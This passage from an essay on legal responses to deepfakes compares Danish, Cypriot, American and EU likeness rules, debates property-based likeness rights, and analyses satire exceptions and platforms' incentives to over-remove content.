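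"Realistic" means that viewers might confuse the imitation with the real person. Discreet fangs or elf ears might not prevent confusion, but neon green skin and pink eyes probably would. A digitally generated painting of the nurse falls outside the rule because nobody would take it for a recording of her. The Danish test therefore depends on how the result looks. This avoids an odd consequence of Kirkpatrick's view, which is that a crude AI cartoon could wrong someone while a lifelike painting does not. The astronaut picture in the nurse's leaving card would be lawful, at least if it stayed among her colleagues, because the draft covers only what people make available to the public.

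According to the explanatory notes, an imitation clearly marked as digitally generated will not normally cause enough confusion to fall under the rule. France's Criminal Code similarly covers generated content about a person only if its artificial nature is neither obvious nor stated, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). In both countries, a label can partly replace consent.

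This works well for the video about medicine, because patients who know it is fake will keep taking their pills, but it works badly when the harm doesn't depend on viewers believing the fake. Rini and Cohen argued that a politician can be forced to deny an obvious fake, and a label on a sexual video of the nurse does little to help her. Denmark and France narrow this gap with separate criminal rules for sexual deepfakes. Still, the new Danish right may not help someone who is humiliated by a labelled fake that isn't sexual.

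Something similar happened to Stampe, who told B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) that someone had turned her profile picture into a video of her speaking. She found it very intrusive to watch her face being manipulated, even if the word "satire" appears at the end. Under her government's draft, that word could count in favour of whoever posted the video.

Under the Danish draft, the nurse could claim compensation without proving that the person who posted the video meant to harm her, and a court could order its removal, but breaking the new rule wouldn't be a crime. The draft also excludes likenesses from a Danish system that lets an organisation license works on behalf of creators who aren't its members, so no organisation could use that system to license the nurse's face. The ministry excluded likenesses because it considers personal characteristics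 too closely tied to a person's personality.

### Cyprus

Cyprus copied much of the Danish proposal and enacted its version first. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* describes Law 29(I)/2026, which the Cypriot parliament passed without public consultation or debate. The law prohibits making a deepfake of someone's appearance, voice or behaviour available to the public without that person's *express* consent, so silence or a default setting would presumably not be enough. The right lasts for 50 years after death, as in Denmark, but Cyprus also provides criminal penalties. Claimants can seek damages, injunctions and, for infringements on a commercial scale, disclosure of financial records.

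The law matters more in Cyprus than it would in Germany because Cyprus had no general right over one's image. People there could rely on the GDPR or the constitutional right to private life, but an actor had no specific claim when an advertiser used his face.

Cyprus's parliament did not specify whether people can license or transfer the new right. It placed the right in a copyright statute, and Cypriot copyright law generally allows people to assign their rights completely, so a court might conclude that an actor can assign the right to his likeness too. A newcomer who badly needs work could then sign away the right to generate his performances worldwide and permanently. The yogurt advertiser in SAG-AFTRA's contract must get consent again for each new kind of scene, but nothing in the Cypriot law requires that.

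### The American measures

The NO FAKES Act, S. 4591, would give every American an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June 2026, but senators blocked it on the floor on 30 September and 17 November.

Under a version introduced in 2025, a living person could license the right but not sell it outright. Each licence could last at most ten years and would require a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A licence for a child could last at most five years and would end when the child turned 18, so the child would not remain bound by it as an adult, as Brooke Shields was. After death, the right would pass to the heirs for ten years. They could renew it as long as they kept making authorised public use of it, up to a limit of 70 years.

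The committee's amendment addresses some of the problems with lookalikes and people who have died. Roll Call reports that it limits liability when a deepfake happens to resemble someone who isn't famous. The hospital that generated "a friendly nurse" would therefore be at less risk of liability if the image looked like our nurse. The limit wouldn't cover a chance resemblance to the actor, perhaps because a model that produces a famous face has probably learned it from pictures of that person. The amendment also sets out how to register rights for people who died in the ten years before the bill becomes law.

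People who distribute unauthorised replicas would face financial penalties. Platforms that don't make a good-faith effort to remove them would also face penalties, of up to $750,000 for each work.

The bill draws on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which gives people a property right in their name, picture and voice. That right lasts for ten years after death and then for as long as somebody keeps using it commercially. Both measures let record labels protect their interest in artists under contract. This helps a singer whose label has the lawyers to pursue fakes, but it also gives the label a stake in how her voice is used.

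The Take It Down Act is much narrower and probably more useful to the nurse. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without her consent, including images made with AI, and platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. She doesn't have to own anything, show that her face has commercial value or find the person who made the picture. But the Act wouldn't require platforms to remove the video about medicine, and it doesn't stop anyone from making a sexual picture in private.

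### Banning the tool

The EU's ban applies earlier in the process, to AI systems themselves. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 7 May 2026 to add it to the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, the ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers systems that produce sexual or intimate pictures of people who haven't consented to them, as well as child sexual abuse material. Before this, the AI Act mainly required people to label deepfakes.

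The AI Act's ban applies most clearly to companies whose products undress women in photographs. Its wider effect depends on how strictly authorities treat general tools such as Grok, whose photo-editing feature had many innocent uses but also produced millions of sexualised pictures. A colleague who makes such a picture at home isn't covered, because the Act doesn't regulate private individuals who use AI for personal purposes.

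The ban refers to consent, but an image generator has no good way to check whether the woman in an uploaded photograph has given it. A cautious developer would refuse all such requests, so in practice her consent may make no difference. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, given what happened when X left the choice to its users.

### Does a property right invite trade?

Hugenholtz, an emeritus professor of information law in Amsterdam, thinks Denmark is wrong to use a form of intellectual property to protect people from deepfakes. He argues that intellectual property rewards people for creating things, and people don't create their own faces. He also objects that such rights exist to encourage trade. Copyright, for example, gives a novelist control over copying so that she can sell permission to copy. A similar right over deepfakes would encourage people to license them, although the law was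 meant to reduce their number.

Hugenholtz's best evidence is from the Netherlands, where a member of parliament has proposed a right that would last for 70 years after death. The accompanying memorandum lists fraud and sexual deepfakes among the dangers, but also presents deepfakes as a business opportunity for performers and mentions ABBA and Kiss. Hugenholtz imagines technology companies buying ordinary people's rights and later selling deepfakes of the dead to their families. He contrasts selling these rights with giving consent under the GDPR, which people can withdraw at any time.

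The European Commission shares some of these doubts. In a letter that Hugenholtz quotes, it told Denmark that stopping imitations of a person might serve other public interests, but not those of intellectual property. Preiss (2026) adds in *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law* that the Commission saw a risk that the draft would breach EU rules and expand platforms' liability.

The objection is stronger against some of these measures than others. Hugenholtz himself says that Denmark's general right would require strict consent, and that only the performers' right could be assigned and licensed. The Danish draft's explanatory notes blur this distinction, because they say that people may transfer by agreement both the consent and the right to use an imitation later. Even so, an ordinary Dane would have much less to sell than a Dutch citizen under the Dutch proposal.

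A property right also probably wouldn't create a trade that wouldn't otherwise exist, since Jacqmein sold the use of his face for $750 under an ordinary contract. A property right changes how much a person can give away and for how long.

The American legal scholar Jennifer Rothman's main concern in *The Right of Publicity* (2018) is that if the right is transferable, people can lose control of their own identities to whoever owns the right. Suppose a nineteen-year-old singer assigns her likeness to a label in her first contract. The label could then generate new performances she dislikes, and object if she made an avatar of herself. Anyone who wanted to use her voice would need the label's consent rather than hers.

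The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act partly addressed this concern by forbidding outright sales during a person's life. But an exclusive ten-year licence can have a similar effect while it lasts, and ten years covers most of many pop musicians' careers. SAG-AFTRA's advertising contract limits each permission to 24 months, while the Cypriot law sets no limit.

Verfassungsblog defends an intellectual property right for performers because a songwriter has well-developed rights over a song, while the singer has much weaker protection for the voice that makes it recognisable. Courts can also calculate damages more easily if voices have a market price. The essay argues that a deepfake uses only a person's outward "shell", since it doesn't reproduce any real moment of her life, and that licensing it is therefore less troubling than selling access to the person herself. That last step is hard to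 accept, because the women de Ruiter discusses, who wanted to shout "That's not me!", knew that the video showed no real moment and still felt it as an attack on them.

But the essay proposes combining commercial licensing with moral rights, which in continental copyright law let an author object to certain treatment of her work even after she has sold it. Kluwer Copyright Blog similarly argues for a core of dignity that no licence can override. An actor could then sell a studio the use of his replica for several films and still stop it from appearing in pornography or in a campaign he finds repugnant. Studios would pay somewhat less for such a licence. This arrangement seems better than an unlimited sale or a ban on licensing, because the actor can earn money from his face without giving up his right to object to the uses that matter most to him.

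### The argument from takedown

Denmark's government says the main purpose of its rule is to get content removed. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a platform of illegal content, but the notice must explain precisely why the content is illegal. Karttunen, in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, reports that Danish lawyers supported the proposal because it would make it easier for victims to give that explanation.

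Suppose the nurse finds the video about medicine on a social network. To claim defamation, she has to explain why it damages her honour. Denmark's identity theft offence requires improper use of her image, and whether a use is improper is a matter of judgement. Under the new rule, she could state in her notice that the video is a realistic imitation of her and that she didn't agree to it. A moderator who has never met her can check most of that within minutes. In *Denmark's unique deepfake law*, Olson (2026) presents the measure as a tool individuals can use for such takedowns, and thinks other countries may follow.

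Hugenholtz replies that people whose likeness has no market value gain little, because laws on privacy, portraits, defamation and data protection already cover them. Karttunen mentions experts who would prefer better enforcement of existing rules. Existing laws may be enough on paper, but a right that takes a lawyer to explain does little for someone who wants a video removed quickly, so a simpler claim would be a real improvement.

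However, the takedown argument doesn't show that the right has to be property. A platform only needs to know that publishing a realistic imitation without consent is illegal, not whether the nurse could sell her right or her grandchildren will inherit it. Denmark could put the same rule in a law on personality rights and make the right non-transferable. According to Karttunen, Danish authorities already say they don't mean to give citizens a copyright in themselves. Karttunen also suggests that the EU may need a new category of illegal content that applies across the EU.

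An EU-wide rule would also require large platforms to block an illegal imitation across the EU. Under the Danish rule alone, they would have to block it only for users in Denmark, so someone in Sweden could still watch it.

### Satire, and who decides

All the new likeness rights include exceptions for satire. The NO FAKES Act exempts parody, news and documentaries, among other things. Denmark's draft exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society, and lets news organisations show some imitations when they report on them. Because of these exceptions, comedians don't need a corrupt mayor's permission for a sketch about his bribes.

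Denmark and Cyprus limit the exception. In the Danish draft, satire loses its protection if it is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, such as their health, reputation or property. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) indicates that the October bill keeps this limit. Cyprus has a similar limit for disinformation that creates a serious risk.

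Some limit is necessary, because otherwise anyone could post a fake of the nurse giving dangerous medical advice and call it a joke. But the wording is vague. Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29* records a question to the Danish minister about a warning from Justitia, a think tank, that Danish law doesn't clearly define "misinformation". Kluwer Copyright Blog asks whether a satirical deepfake of a minister is disinformation because it shows something untrue, or protected criticism because its falsity is the joke. Nearly all satire about real people shows something untrue, and reputation is on the Danish list of interests, so a politician could argue that any effective sketch endangers his reputation.

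The Danish notes try to prevent this with a test of how clearly the imitation is satire. A video of the mayor bathing in banknotes is safe, since nobody could think it happened. A realistic video of him accepting an envelope in a car park is riskier, because it might have happened. The test is a sensible way to protect viewers, but it gives the least protection to satire that must seem plausible for a while, such as Jordan Peele's video of Obama. Kluwer Copyright Blog suggests a stricter standard for Cyprus, under which satire would lose its protection only if it materially misleads people and the risk is concrete, with an especially high threshold for political criticism. Danish courts could reasonably read their rule in the same way.

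Stampe has reason to want a limit. She told B.T. that people misused the politician Karsten Hønge's likeness in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland. She accepts that drawing the line will be difficult and says the courts will have to do it. But most disputes will never reach a court. A platform will receive a complaint and decide whether to keep the video up.

Platforms have a financial reason to remove too much. Let *v* be what a video is worth to the platform, *L* the penalty for wrongly keeping it, and *p* the chance that a court would impose that penalty. The platform does better by removing the video whenever

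*p* > *v* / *L*

If the sketch about the mayor earns the platform $10 and the penalty is $750,000, removal pays off even when *p* is one in 75,000. The actual pressure would be weaker because $750,000 is the maximum penalty and applies only to platforms that don't make a good-faith effort. But a moderator with two minutes to spare would see the lawful sketch and the unlawful fake as equally risky. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told Roll Call that the bill would push platforms to remove lawful content aggressively. The group has a commercial interest in making this claim, but the arithmetic supports it.

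The industry is divided over the bill, which TikTok and YouTube support. YouTube already runs a likeness detection system with its own exception for parody, so complying would probably cost it less than it would cost a small competitor. Senators Mike Lee and Ted Cruz were among those who raised free speech concerns in committee. Alex Padilla thought the new version was substantially better, but wanted its obligations better suited to the different kinds of company it would cover, including music streaming services and game developers.

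As a safeguard, the bill lets people file a counter-notification to contest a removal they think was a mistake. But if the mayor complains about the sketch four days before an election, the platform may not restore it until after the vote.

Legislators could reduce this problem by setting different removal speeds for different kinds of content. A sexual fake of the nurse should come down at once, because satire rarely needs such images and more people see it every hour. The Take It Down Act already treats them separately. A political video could stay up with a prominent label until the poster has had a short time to respond, unless it encourages something dangerous or gives the wrong voting date. The mayor would have to tolerate the sketch for a few days, but most politicians already tolerate more than that from cartoonists.
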